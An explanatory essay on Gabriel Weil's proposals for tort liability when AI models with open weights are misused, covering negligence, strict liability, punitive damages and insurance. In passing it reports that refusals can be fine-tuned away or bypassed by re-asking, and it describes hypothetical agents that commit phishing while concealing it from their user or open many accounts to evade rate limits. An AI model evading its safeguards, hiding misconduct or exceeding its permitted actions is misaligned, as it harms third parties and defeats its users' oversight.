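# Gabriel Weil on liability for releasing AI models with open weights

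## What Weil claims and the law he starts from

An AI developer trains a language model and publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. A stranger downloads a copy and uses it to hurt someone. The victim sues the developer, perhaps because the stranger can't be found or has no money. A court must decide whether the developer owes compensation for harm that somebody else did with the model.

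Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, studies who should pay when AI systems cause harm. Harvard's profile of him lists posts at Touro University Law Center and the Institute for Law & AI, and earlier jobs in climate policy. In general, he thinks developers should pay for harm to third parties, meaning people who are neither the developer nor a user of the system, because those people had no say in whether to run the risk. He treats open weights as a complication and has not said that whoever releases them should always pay.

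Weil draws on his climate background in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), an essay first published on the legal site Lawfare, where he compares AI with greenhouse gases. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A tax does this well for carbon, because analysts can estimate how much a ton of emissions adds to climate risk, while nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emission. Weil thinks AI is roughly the reverse. The risk a given model adds is hard to estimate in advance, but an injury is easier to trace afterwards to a system and the people behind it, so he prefers lawsuits to taxes. Open weights make that tracing harder, since a copy may pass through several hands before it does any damage.

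### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish open weights from traditional open source. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can still run the model on their own machines and change it, which is what matters for liability.

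A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for abuse, ban users, repair failed safeguards, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are released. Copies spread to private systems that nobody can monitor. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Refusals depend on the weights, so anyone who has the weights can often remove the refusals easily by fine-tuning, which means training the model further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning is sometimes unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers only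 had to ask again a few times.

Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened while users were adapting a model for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms do little to make up for weakened safeguards. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway.

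Open-weight models whose safety behaviour has been deliberately removed are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged those originals into 8,164 compressed copies, often under separate accounts, so deleting an original leaves the copies in place. An earlier study of criminal uses, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of about 15,000 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical model is downloaded. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million downloads. The two studies used different methods to find and sort models, so the lower count in the later study doesn't show a decline.

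The best open models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability among the open models it tested. There are not thousands of near-frontier models circulating without safeguards, though. The most common size in the 10a Labs data was 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, and 41% of the entries were in that range.

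### Three routes to liability

Weil explains the law most fully in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview from July 2025. Judges, rather than legislatures, have made most American liability law, case by case. Weil thinks it is still quite uncertain how they will apply it to AI, so much of what follows is his forecast.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In Weil's summary, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that was physical, not purely emotional. The breach must be both the factual cause of the injury and its "proximate" cause (one close enough to the injury for a court to count). In an AI case, this means finding a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, that this company skipped, and that would have prevented the injury.

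Industry practice matters here, though unevenly. A company that falls below the standard of its industry gives the plaintiff evidence of a breach, but a company that meets the standard has not thereby proved that it took reasonable care, since a whole industry can be careless. Weil also mentions a formula that lawyers associate with the judge Learned Hand. A defendant acts unreasonably by omitting a precaution if

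B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss which the precaution would remove. Suppose a filter costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million, so leaving the filter out is unreasonable. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, because they rarely have the numbers, and Weil treats the formula as a rough guide.

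**Products liability** applies to a commercial seller whose defective product injures someone. It is strict, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Weil sees several obstacles to using it against AI developers. Courts usually class software as a service, and a model that a company fine-tunes for a single customer is not a mass product. He also says that free models fall outside products liability, so a developer that gives its weights away would not be liable under it even if courts began to treat software as a product.

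He does not think victims lose much by this. The law recognises three sorts of product defect. Manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the rest, rarely arise with software. Companies can easily avoid warning defects with disclaimers. That leaves design defects, and to prove one the plaintiff generally has to point to an alternative design that would have prevented the injury and was reasonable given its effect on price and performance. This is close to the negligence inquiry. Victims of a free model do lose one advantage, because judging a product can be easier than proving what people inside a company did or failed to do.

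Weil and the legal scholar Bryan Choi both hold that a developer that gives weights away can still be liable for negligence. For Weil, negligence is the main claim now available against such a developer. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* criticises the assumption that an open-source label protects a developer from suit. It traces that assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited theory under which charities were not liable for the harm they caused.

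**Abnormally dangerous activities** are uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when people carry them out carefully. Someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble, however carefully they planned the blast. A related rule makes the owner of a pet tiger pay when it bites someone. This is strict liability in the full sense. Weil argues that courts could treat training and deploying frontier AI systems the same way, and that this would not require a major change in doctrine if judges understood the risks as he does. He does not expect courts to do so by default, because judges would find it odd to class a branch of software development with explosives.

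He wants this treatment only for work that pushes AI capabilities forward. He thinks negligence works reasonably well for companies that build ordinary applications on top of models. It is less clear which rule he would apply to an open model several months behind the frontier, though in the Cognitive Revolution interview he lists releasing the weights of a sufficiently risky model among the activities that might qualify for this treatment, provided the risks outweigh the social benefits.

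Weil also mentions a more speculative option, vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong in law, so courts would need a new theory to hold its developer liable this way.

### Why Weil finds negligence too narrow

Weil objects to how courts apply the negligence standard in practice. If a driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people, or whether the driver needed an SUV when a smaller car would have done. Weil concedes that no formal rule excludes these last two questions, which also bear on whether the driver behaved reasonably. He expects courts to be similarly narrow in AI cases, asking which standard precautions the developer took, but probably not whether it should have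 trained or released the model at all.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Noema*, gives an example about a closed model. Suppose OpenAI does all the usual fine-tuning and testing before it releases a model, and someone then gets past the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. A developer that publishes weights is in much the same position, though it has more reason to expect the safeguards to fail.

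Open weights create a further difficulty that Weil does not spell out: a safeguard that is easy to remove can weaken the victim's negligence case. The plaintiff has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. If the wrongdoer could have fine-tuned the refusals away anyway, a claim that the developer did too little refusal training fails on causation. The plaintiff might find some training-stage measure that survives later modification, but would have to show that it was available at reasonable cost. Otherwise, the only precaution sure to have kept this copy from the wrongdoer was withholding the weights, and Weil expects courts not to examine that decision.

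His forecast is open to some doubt. The Hand formula allows a court to treat non-release as the precaution and the lost benefits of release as its burden. Driving is also an imperfect comparison. Millions of people drive every day without recording why, whereas a company decides to release a powerful model only occasionally, often after formal safety tests whose results a plaintiff could show a jury. A judge might well find that decision easier to examine than a motorist's decision to drive. Weil's claim is about what courts usually do, and he supports it with an analogy, citing no AI rulings.

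His second objection, which does not depend on that forecast, is that negligence rewards companies for adopting established precautions, and nobody yet has precautions that make very capable systems reliably safe. A company can follow every accepted practice and still release something dangerous. Under strict liability it would still pay for the resulting harm, which gives it a reason to look for better safeguards or to wait until they exist. In the Lawfare essay, Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

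Compensatory damages are not enough for the largest harms, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from functioning, and then no one could collect. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. Courts would award them in cases of smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the catastrophes they risked as well as the harm they did.

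### What he has said about open weights

Weil states his view mainly in two sentences from 2024. In the *Noema* essay, he writes that "it is plausible that the model developer could be held liable" when someone does harm with an open-weights model, "even in a somewhat modified form". In the Lawfare essay, he writes that Meta "could plausibly be held liable" if a terrorist group did harm with a modified copy of Meta's Llama 4.

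These are predictions about what a court might do. He does not say in either place that the developer should always pay, how the plaintiff would win, or how much modification "somewhat" allows. Both sentences come from passages about the limits of liability, where his main concern is a less direct harm. A company releases weights, rival laboratories learn from them and catch up, a leading laboratory responds by rushing out a careless product, and that product hurts someone. Weil thinks no court would make the first company pay for that, and in the Lawfare essay he suggests that some direct regulation of open release may be needed as a result.

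In the 2025 interview, Weil grants that no safeguard on an open model will do much to prevent misuse. He finds it plausible that developers should therefore always be liable when someone misuses one, but adds that this depends on the benefits of open weights. These spoken answers to a host's hypotheticals are less exact than the essays but much fuller. He has kept to his larger position since then, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk in which he would argue for strict liability.

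Two state bills that Weil helped legislators draft, one in Rhode Island and one in New York, set out his approach most precisely. They would make developers strictly liable for certain harms that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen. As he describes them to Cognitive Revolution, the bills create no new liability for misuse or malicious modification, so someone deliberately hurt by a stranger using a downloaded model would still have to sue under existing law.

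## Deciding which standard applies to the harm

A court following Weil's approach would first ask what the user wanted. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he distinguishes between harm that a user intended, harm that a system did against its user's wishes, and mistakes by a system that was not good enough at its job. The developer faces a different rule in each case.

### Alignment failures, capability failures and misuse

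An **alignment failure** is harm from conduct that the user neither wanted nor asked for. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals identities because that is the easiest way to make money. It covers its tracks well enough that a careful user would not notice. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that wider use of agents had made questions of liability much more urgent.

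The victims would lose a suit against the user, because the user took reasonable care. They might also lose against the developer, because they would have to name a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, and such a precaution may not exist. Weil would make the developer strictly liable for foreseeable harms of this kind, and would read "foreseeable" broadly. If no one downstream of the developer is at fault, he thinks the developer should pay rather than the victim. He also thinks people who disagree about AI risk could accept this rule, because a developer who believes alignment failures are rare should expect to pay very little under it.

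Weil called one example from Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, an edge case. A coding agent is told to finish a job as fast as possible, so it opens a thousand accounts to get around an outside service's limit on requests per account, and crashes the service. The user got the speed they asked for, but not in a way they had in mind. Weil considered how a court would treat a human who had behaved the same way. He was more definite about a chatbot that encourages someone who is thinking of attacking strangers. That might be an alignment failure, but a human does the harm, and he does not include it among the cases that call for strict liability.

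A **capability failure** happens when a system tries to do what its user wanted but does it badly. Weil's example is a self-driving car that crashes. He would ask whether a human driver would be liable for the same crash, and he would likewise compare medical systems with human doctors. Human drivers do not pay for every accident, and a stricter rule for machines could slow the spread of technology that prevents injuries on average. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), which Weil co-wrote, goes further and suggests easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. Weil does not think the human benchmark should be permanent, and he expects the standard to rise to match what machines can do once they have taken over a task completely.

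**Misuse** is harm that the user intended. Labenz cloned Taylor Swift's voice on commercial calling services and had the clone ask for donations to food banks, as a scammer might. For misuse, Weil would first ask whether the developer took reasonable care. If it did, he would hold it strictly liable only where the model's risks to outsiders exceed its benefits to them. He is more cautious about imposing liability for misuse because the capabilities that help a scammer often also make the model useful to everyone else, so a developer may be unable to remove the risk without losing much of the benefit.

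The same theft can therefore fall under two rules. If the agent in the phishing example acted on its own, the developer is strictly liable. If the user asked for the scam, the victims have to prove negligence or show that the model's risks outweigh its benefits. Open weights make it harder to establish which happened, a problem Weil does not discuss. A company that runs its own model may have a record of the user's instructions. The developer has no such record when somebody runs a downloaded copy on a private machine, and a user who is sued has a reason to blame the model.

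### Reasonable care when users can remove the safeguards

Most worries about open weights are about misuse, so the first standard to apply is usually reasonable care. Open release changes the result of the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose a developer can spend $3 million on refusal training against a type of attack that would do $2 billion of damage. On a closed model, the training would cut the chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points. This would reduce expected harm by $10 million, so reasonable care requires the training. If the developer instead publishes the weights and 19 out of 20 would-be attackers fine-tune the refusals away, the same training cuts the chance of an attack by only 0.025 percentage points, which reduces expected harm by $500,000. The training then costs six times what it saves, so reasonable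 care no longer requires it.

A real court would probably still expect some refusal training, because it stops people who wouldn't bother to fine-tune a model. But that does little to help the victim of a determined attacker. Keeping the weights private, with the refusals intact, is the precaution that would have helped. In the example, it would have prevented the full $10 million of expected harm, but society would lose whatever good the open release does.

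Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) states categorically that, under current law, "simply not building or deploying the AI systems" does not count as a reasonable precaution. He says there that he is highly confident in his account of existing law. In the 2025 interview, he described the point as a habit of courts, not a formal rule. The later version is better for plaintiffs, because a lawyer can at least ask a judge to depart from a habit.

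Either way, a developer whose safeguards are nearly useless may not be liable for their weakness. Weil tentatively answers that developers might always be liable when someone misuses open weights. His answer depends on a test that he acknowledges is "not quite normal negligence". The test would determine how far strict liability extends based on whether the step that created the main risk, which might be training the model or releasing it, was good for society overall. He expects the test to make developers liable in many misuse cases, though he gives no example of an open model that would fail it.

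### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The argument would change if developers had a safeguard that attackers could not easily remove. Some of the best protections for closed models don't work for models with open weights. Labenz mentions a filter that Anthropic runs alongside one of its models to catch dangerous biological requests. As he recalls, the filter adds a mid-single-digit percentage to computing costs and makes dangerous answers at least ten times rarer. But someone who downloads a model can choose not to run such a filter.

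Companies that host open models for paying customers could run a filter, although it would not stop an attacker who runs the model at home. Labenz asked whether firms such as Together AI must now run one. Weil replied that one company's adoption of a measure does not make it compulsory for everyone. A victim could still argue under the Hand formula that a host should have run the filter because it would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented.

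Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more promising approach for open weights than refusal training, which teaches the model not to answer but leaves the knowledge in it. An attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which could take far more skill and computing power than removing refusals. Filtering would protect less if the attacker could paste the relevant documents into a prompt. It would also do little about scams, since persuasive writing is not a specialised body of knowledge that a developer can cut out.

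To persuade a court, an experiment would need to train otherwise similar models with and without the filtering, fine-tune both on dangerous material, and measure how much effort it takes for the filtered model to match the other. It would also have to test whether filtering makes the model worse at legitimate work, such as ordinary biology, because that loss is part of the burden of the precaution.

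Suppose filtering costs $4 million and stops half of the attackers in the earlier example, even after they try to fine-tune the model. It would cut the chance of the $2 billion attack by a quarter of a percentage point, reducing the expected harm by $5 million, so leaving it out would now be unreasonable. The plaintiff could also name a precaution other than withholding the weights, but would still have to show that filtering would probably have stopped this particular attacker.

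Weil said a plaintiff is better off pointing to a competitor that already uses a safeguard, but can also succeed by showing that the safeguard was clearly available at a reasonable cost. Labenz wondered whether philanthropists could raise the standard for everyone else by funding startups to adopt the strictest safety measures. Weil doubted that this alone would create an industry standard, but he thought credible public demonstrations would make negligence easier to prove against companies that ignored them.

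Timing matters more for open models than for closed ones because data filtering has to happen before training, and a developer cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded. If courts judge care by what was known at the time of release, a method proved in 2027 would not help people injured by a model released in 2026, even if the injury came years later.

### Damages for a near miss

Once the developer is liable, the court has to decide how much the developer owes. Labenz suggested a case in which someone uses a model to make a pathogen that sickens a few people but doesn't spread from person to person. Weil usually illustrates near misses with alignment failures, but he would allow punitive damages here too, as long as the victims first establish liability under the rules for misuse. They might not be able to do so if the model had open weights and the developer took every reasonable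 precaution.

Suppose they do, and five victims have each suffered $200,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would be $1 million. Suppose also that, at release, a reasonable developer would have estimated a 0.1% chance that someone would use the model to cause a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which Weil would make the developer pay as punitive damages.

An award of $1 billion is enough only if the developer was certain to face a suit like this one. But often there will be no near miss, or nobody will trace it to the model. The table shows what happens if the developer expects a successful suit only some of the time.

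| Chance of a successful near-miss suit | Expected payment if the award is $1 billion | Award needed to make the expected payment $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $100 billion |

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the formula from his paper. Each plaintiff would receive punitive damages of

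S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's loss and CT is the total compensable harm. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. EP would be high for a victim of the failed pathogen, since measures that prevented a small outbreak would probably help prevent a pandemic, and low for someone defrauded with the same model. Weil wants this adjustment to have a large effect, because companies might otherwise work to eliminate small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk.

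Whether rare near misses lead to larger awards depends on CT, which Weil describes in two ways. He first defines it as the compensable harm the developer should have *expected* to cause. If there was a 10% chance of this $1 million outbreak and no other compensable harm was likely, CT is $100,000. With the last fraction set at one, each victim then receives $2 billion, and the five together receive the $10 billion in the table. Later in the same post, he says that estimating CT only requires working out how much harm the system has *actually* done. That makes CT $1 million, and the five victims share $1 billion however unlikely the suit was.

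His examples are inconsistent on this point. In the Lawfare essay, Weil imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, which does $100,000 of harm to each person's health. The system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so he divides $2 billion among them, without increasing the total to account for the chance that the trial might never have come to light. In the 2025 interview, however, he says that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe requires at least a 1% chance of a warning shot if the largest insurable loss is $1 trillion. This works only if the award can rise to $1 trillion, a hundred times the expected harm of $10 billion. He says he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, which requires the first definition.

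Larger awards are meant to make up for damages that nobody could pay, but eventually they too become too large to pay. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil said he understood insurance policies to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it could buy more cover. At $10 billion, the middle row of the table is just about insurable and the bottom row is not. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his scheme fails for catastrophes that rarely give any warning. It might still help if safety measures are cheap enough that a company would adopt them to avoid part of the liability. Where a company would not, he wants a regulator that can stop it from training or deploying the model.

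Weil's scheme is harder to apply to open release. Anonymous copies make a successful suit less likely, so the award must be larger. Weil also assumes that a company will withdraw a system after a near miss, so that a court can add up the harm and treat any modified version separately. But a developer cannot withdraw published weights, and a second group could try the same pathogen with the same model while the first lawsuit was still in progress. To be consistent, a court would have to include in N the risk from every copy over the years people are likely to use it, which is much harder to estimate than the risk from a product the company can switch off.

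Existing law would not allow most of this. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and constitutional limits discourage awards that are many times the victim's loss. In the pathogen case, even the $1 billion award is a thousand times the compensation. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Courts could class AI development as abnormally dangerous without affecting other industries, but he sees no way for them to relax the rules on punitive damages for AI alone. He therefore thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation.

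*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) questions whether the scheme would work even if the law allowed it. Small harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and an occasional huge award gives companies a noisy signal about what to fix. The paper instead favors having the government insure these risks and charge developers according to the danger. Weil had already argued on AXRP that juries need only be roughly right on average, because companies respond to the payment they expect. That is a reasonable answer to random error over a long series of cases, but it is less convincing for near misses so rare that a company may see only one or two awards before deciding on its next release.

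Weil continued to press for new law in October 2026, when *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Just Security, which published the article, now lists him at the University of Houston Law Center on its author page, *Gabe Weil*.

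## Deciding whether the benefits of openness should reduce liability

A developer that gives away a model's weights cannot raise prices to cover the harm the model does, as it could if it charged for access. It earns little from the release, has no way to charge risky users more, and cannot stop anyone who has a copy from using it. Much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, such as startups that build on the model and researchers who study it. If the developer must also pay for any harm criminals do with the model, it will probably keep the weights private, even when publishing them would do far more good than harm.

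Ostrowski (2024), in *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, wants the law to pursue people who use models illegally and leave developers alone. He fears that rules on development would concentrate AI in a few large companies. He cites an estimate that open-source machine-learning software created $30 billion of value worldwide in 2022. That figure covers the whole field, including programming tools that pose little danger, so it is a poor guide to the value of one more set of weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) adds that decades of experience with open-source software contradict the idea that open models are inherently riskier. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed under some protection from lawsuits.

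The dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organizations signed a letter defending open weights. It argues that people should be responsible for the choices they control. Users control deliberate misuse, but the essay also accepts that developers control training and release, so its principle does not excuse a reckless release.

Developers may also gain more from openness than the objection assumes. Ostrowski mentions that IBM invested $1 billion in the open-source system Linux to weaken Microsoft, and that Meta found outside ideas easier to use after it published its PyTorch software. A fair estimate of what a developer gains from a release would include benefits like these.

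### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by state senator Scott Wiener, brought the argument into politics. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

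Open-source advocates expected the bill to discourage releases, even though it did not ban open weights and its shutdown rule did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source and academic work. In June 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in a post that liability should apply only to specific applications, never to the base model. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites Ng's post as an example of the view that developers should owe nothing for enabling misuse, and calls that view indefensible.

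Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the veto did not settle the argument about openness.

Weil told Cognitive Revolution that the final bill hardly changed liability law, because it codified the duty of reasonable care that developers already have under negligence law. This is mostly right, but courts sometimes rule that a defendant owed no duty. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who do not have to check that their customers have valid driving licences. A developer of open weights might hope for a similar ruling, which the bill would have made harder to get. The bill would also have added burdens other than liability, by requiring safety plans and audits.

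The episode helps explain why Weil's own bills leave out misuse. He says the public argument over SB 1047's liability rules was almost entirely about misuse, and that such rules are easy to attack by asking whether a knife maker should pay for a stabbing.

### Weil's replies to the innovation objection

Weil gives three replies to the objection that liability deters innovation. He developed them for AI in general, and they work less well when applied to open weights.

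In the Lawfare essay, Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, deters a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. In 2025 Weil compared it to charging companies for pollution, even when they pollute while making something useful like steel. This works because a mill sells its steel. If buyers won't pay enough to cover the cost of the pollution, the mill is probably doing more harm than good. A developer that publishes weights is more like a mill that gives its steel away, so its income is a poor measure of what the product is worth. In *The limits of liability*, Weil assumes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, but people who download a model for free are not customers in this sense.

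Weil's second reply is that governments should reward public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. He says that excusing developers from liability is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the article that Weil's Lawfare essay answered, doubts that subsidies would solve the problem. However large its grant, a developer that must pay for any attack has a reason to make its model refuse requests for code that could help an attacker, even if such code usually has an innocent purpose. Only a subsidy for that particular capability would change the decision, and legislatures are unlikely to create one.

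Ramakrishnan's point is weaker for open-weight models. Users can remove the refusals, so the developer's main decision is whether to publish, which a prize for publishing would directly affect. But his point regains force if developers start filtering their training data. A developer worried about lawsuits might remove too much ordinary biology, and a prize for publishing would not prevent that.

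Weil's third reply is that liability encourages developers to adopt safeguards that reduce risk without losing much benefit. Closed models have several of these. For open weights, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes as promising both tamper-resistant designs and "machine unlearning", which erases selected knowledge from a trained model. Developers can't yet rely on either.

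Delaying release is a simpler safeguard, and nobody can fine-tune it away. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave a powerful closed model to selected organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A developer of open weights could do the same, giving defenders time to find and fix their weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that the lead of closed models over open ones leaves time for warning and preparation against AI takeover. It describes human misuse as more troubling. Delay helps only against attacks that defenders can prepare for, and it does little for the victims of ordinary scams.

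### The threshold test

Weil accepts that his first reply "runs into trouble" with open source, because a developer can't pay for harm with benefits it doesn't capture.

This is why Weil proposes a threshold test for misuse, under which a careful developer is strictly liable only if the risks to people other than the developer and its customers exceed the benefits to those people. He would not reduce liability in this way for alignment failures, where he would use subsidies to reward public benefits instead.

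Suppose an open release would bring its developer $50 million after costs. It would also provide $800 million of external benefit and cause $200 million of expected misuse harm. The developer has taken reasonable care, and will publish only if it expects to make money. These figures are invented. Society's net gain is

$50 million + $800 million − $200 million = $650 million.

Under strict liability, the developer would earn $50 million and expect to pay $200 million, so it would keep the weights private and society would lose the $650 million. Under Weil's test, negligence would apply instead because the external benefit exceeds the external risk, so the developer would publish the weights.

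If the expected harm rose to $2 billion, publishing would leave society $1.15 billion worse off. The developer would still publish under a negligence rule, assuming the court does not treat publication itself as careless. Under Weil's test, the developer would be strictly liable and so would not publish.

| Rule | Expected harm of $200 million | Expected harm of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Publishes: society gains $650 million | Publishes: society loses $1.15 billion |
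| Strict liability | Withholds: society forgoes $650 million | Withholds: society avoids the loss |
| Weil's threshold test | Publishes: society gains $650 million | Withholds: society avoids the loss |
| Strict liability with a $160 million subsidy | Publishes: society gains $650 million | Withholds: society avoids the loss |

In this example, a subsidy of just over $150 million would be enough for the useful release to go ahead, while the harmful one would need more than $1.95 billion. The government therefore has a lot of room for error, though taxpayers would have to pay for the subsidy. A subsidy would also keep the developer's incentive to reduce harm. Under the threshold test, a developer whose release passes has little reason to adopt a safeguard that negligence law does not require, which is Weil's own objection to negligence.

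The test also changes liability abruptly. A careful developer owes nothing if the expected harm is $790 million but is liable for all of the harm if the figure is $810 million, even though society would still gain $40 million from publication once the developer's revenue is counted.

Making the developer pay only a share of the harm would reduce this problem. In the example, a 20% share would cost $40 million in the first case and $400 million in the second, so the developer would make the right decision in both. *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (Gans, 2026) models a service that attackers, defenders and ordinary users all buy, and finds that partial liability is best under some conditions and zero liability under others. One reason to limit liability is that people who expect compensation defend themselves less, which makes attacks more profitable. Gans also finds that competing providers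 may drop useful guardrails if liability is too low. His results don't transfer directly to open weights, because the providers in his model charge a price and can keep their guardrails in place. If an open-weight release earns nothing, the developer has no revenue from it to cover even a 20% share.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without open publication. If the expected harm is $600 million, the release passes Weil's test because the harm is less than the $800 million of external benefit. But suppose the developer could instead give access only to approved users, earning the same revenue and providing $300 million of external benefit with almost no misuse. Compared with that option, publishing openly would add $500 million of benefit and about $600 million of harm. A court should therefore compare the release with the best realistic alternative, which Weil's short description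 of the test does not mention.

### Who could estimate the benefits and risks

A judge would probably have to make the comparison. Weil explained on AXRP that judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, because that is a question of law, while juries decide the facts and the damages. The Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, partly supports his test, because it lists whether an activity's value to the community outweighs its danger as a factor for courts to consider. The newer Third Restatement drops that factor and excludes activities in common use. Ramakrishnan expects this exclusion to become a problem as more developers produce models with dangerous capabilities. He also notes that courts generally refuse to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, as opposed to users.

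The benefits would be hard to measure. Download counts show interest in a model, but not how much better off it made people than the next best model would have. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than closed AI does, and would put the burden of proof on its advocates. A judge needs to know only whether the total benefits exceed the total harms, so rough estimates may be enough when one is much larger than the other.

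Catastrophic risks make a wide gap less likely. A 0.02% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected harm of $200 million, and a 0.2% chance is $2 billion. The two examples in the table could therefore differ only in a small probability that experts dispute. Weil recommends liability partly because it does not require people to agree about AI risk in advance. The threshold test loses much of that advantage in misuse cases, because the court must estimate the risk to decide which rule applies.

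Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can take external benefits into account without a separate test. Courts can limit a developer's duty, or dismiss weak claims early, when liability would suppress something valuable. For example, publishing a model that is good at hacking might help some attackers but help defenders more, although he says the balance is an open question. He also doubts that courts can draw a clear line around "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code does. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how much harm the capability is likely to cause and how strong the reasons for release are, which negligence already considers.

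He and Weil would agree about the $200 million example. They might also agree about the $2 billion one, if a court were willing to find that publishing the model was itself careless. Weil wants strict liability in the second case because he expects courts to avoid that question. If courts would decide it, his test adds much less.

### Requiring insurance before release

Liability has little effect on a developer that could never pay the damages. In the Lawfare essay, Weil proposes that legislatures require insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or raise enough money from investors to cover its own risk, could not deploy the model. Deployment would then depend partly on an insurer, which is probably more cautious than the developer. The developer would also have to pay for risk before any lawsuit. Insurers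 could require particular safeguards or charge less when a developer showed that its own were effective. The abstract of Weil's main paper extends the requirement to training as well as deployment.

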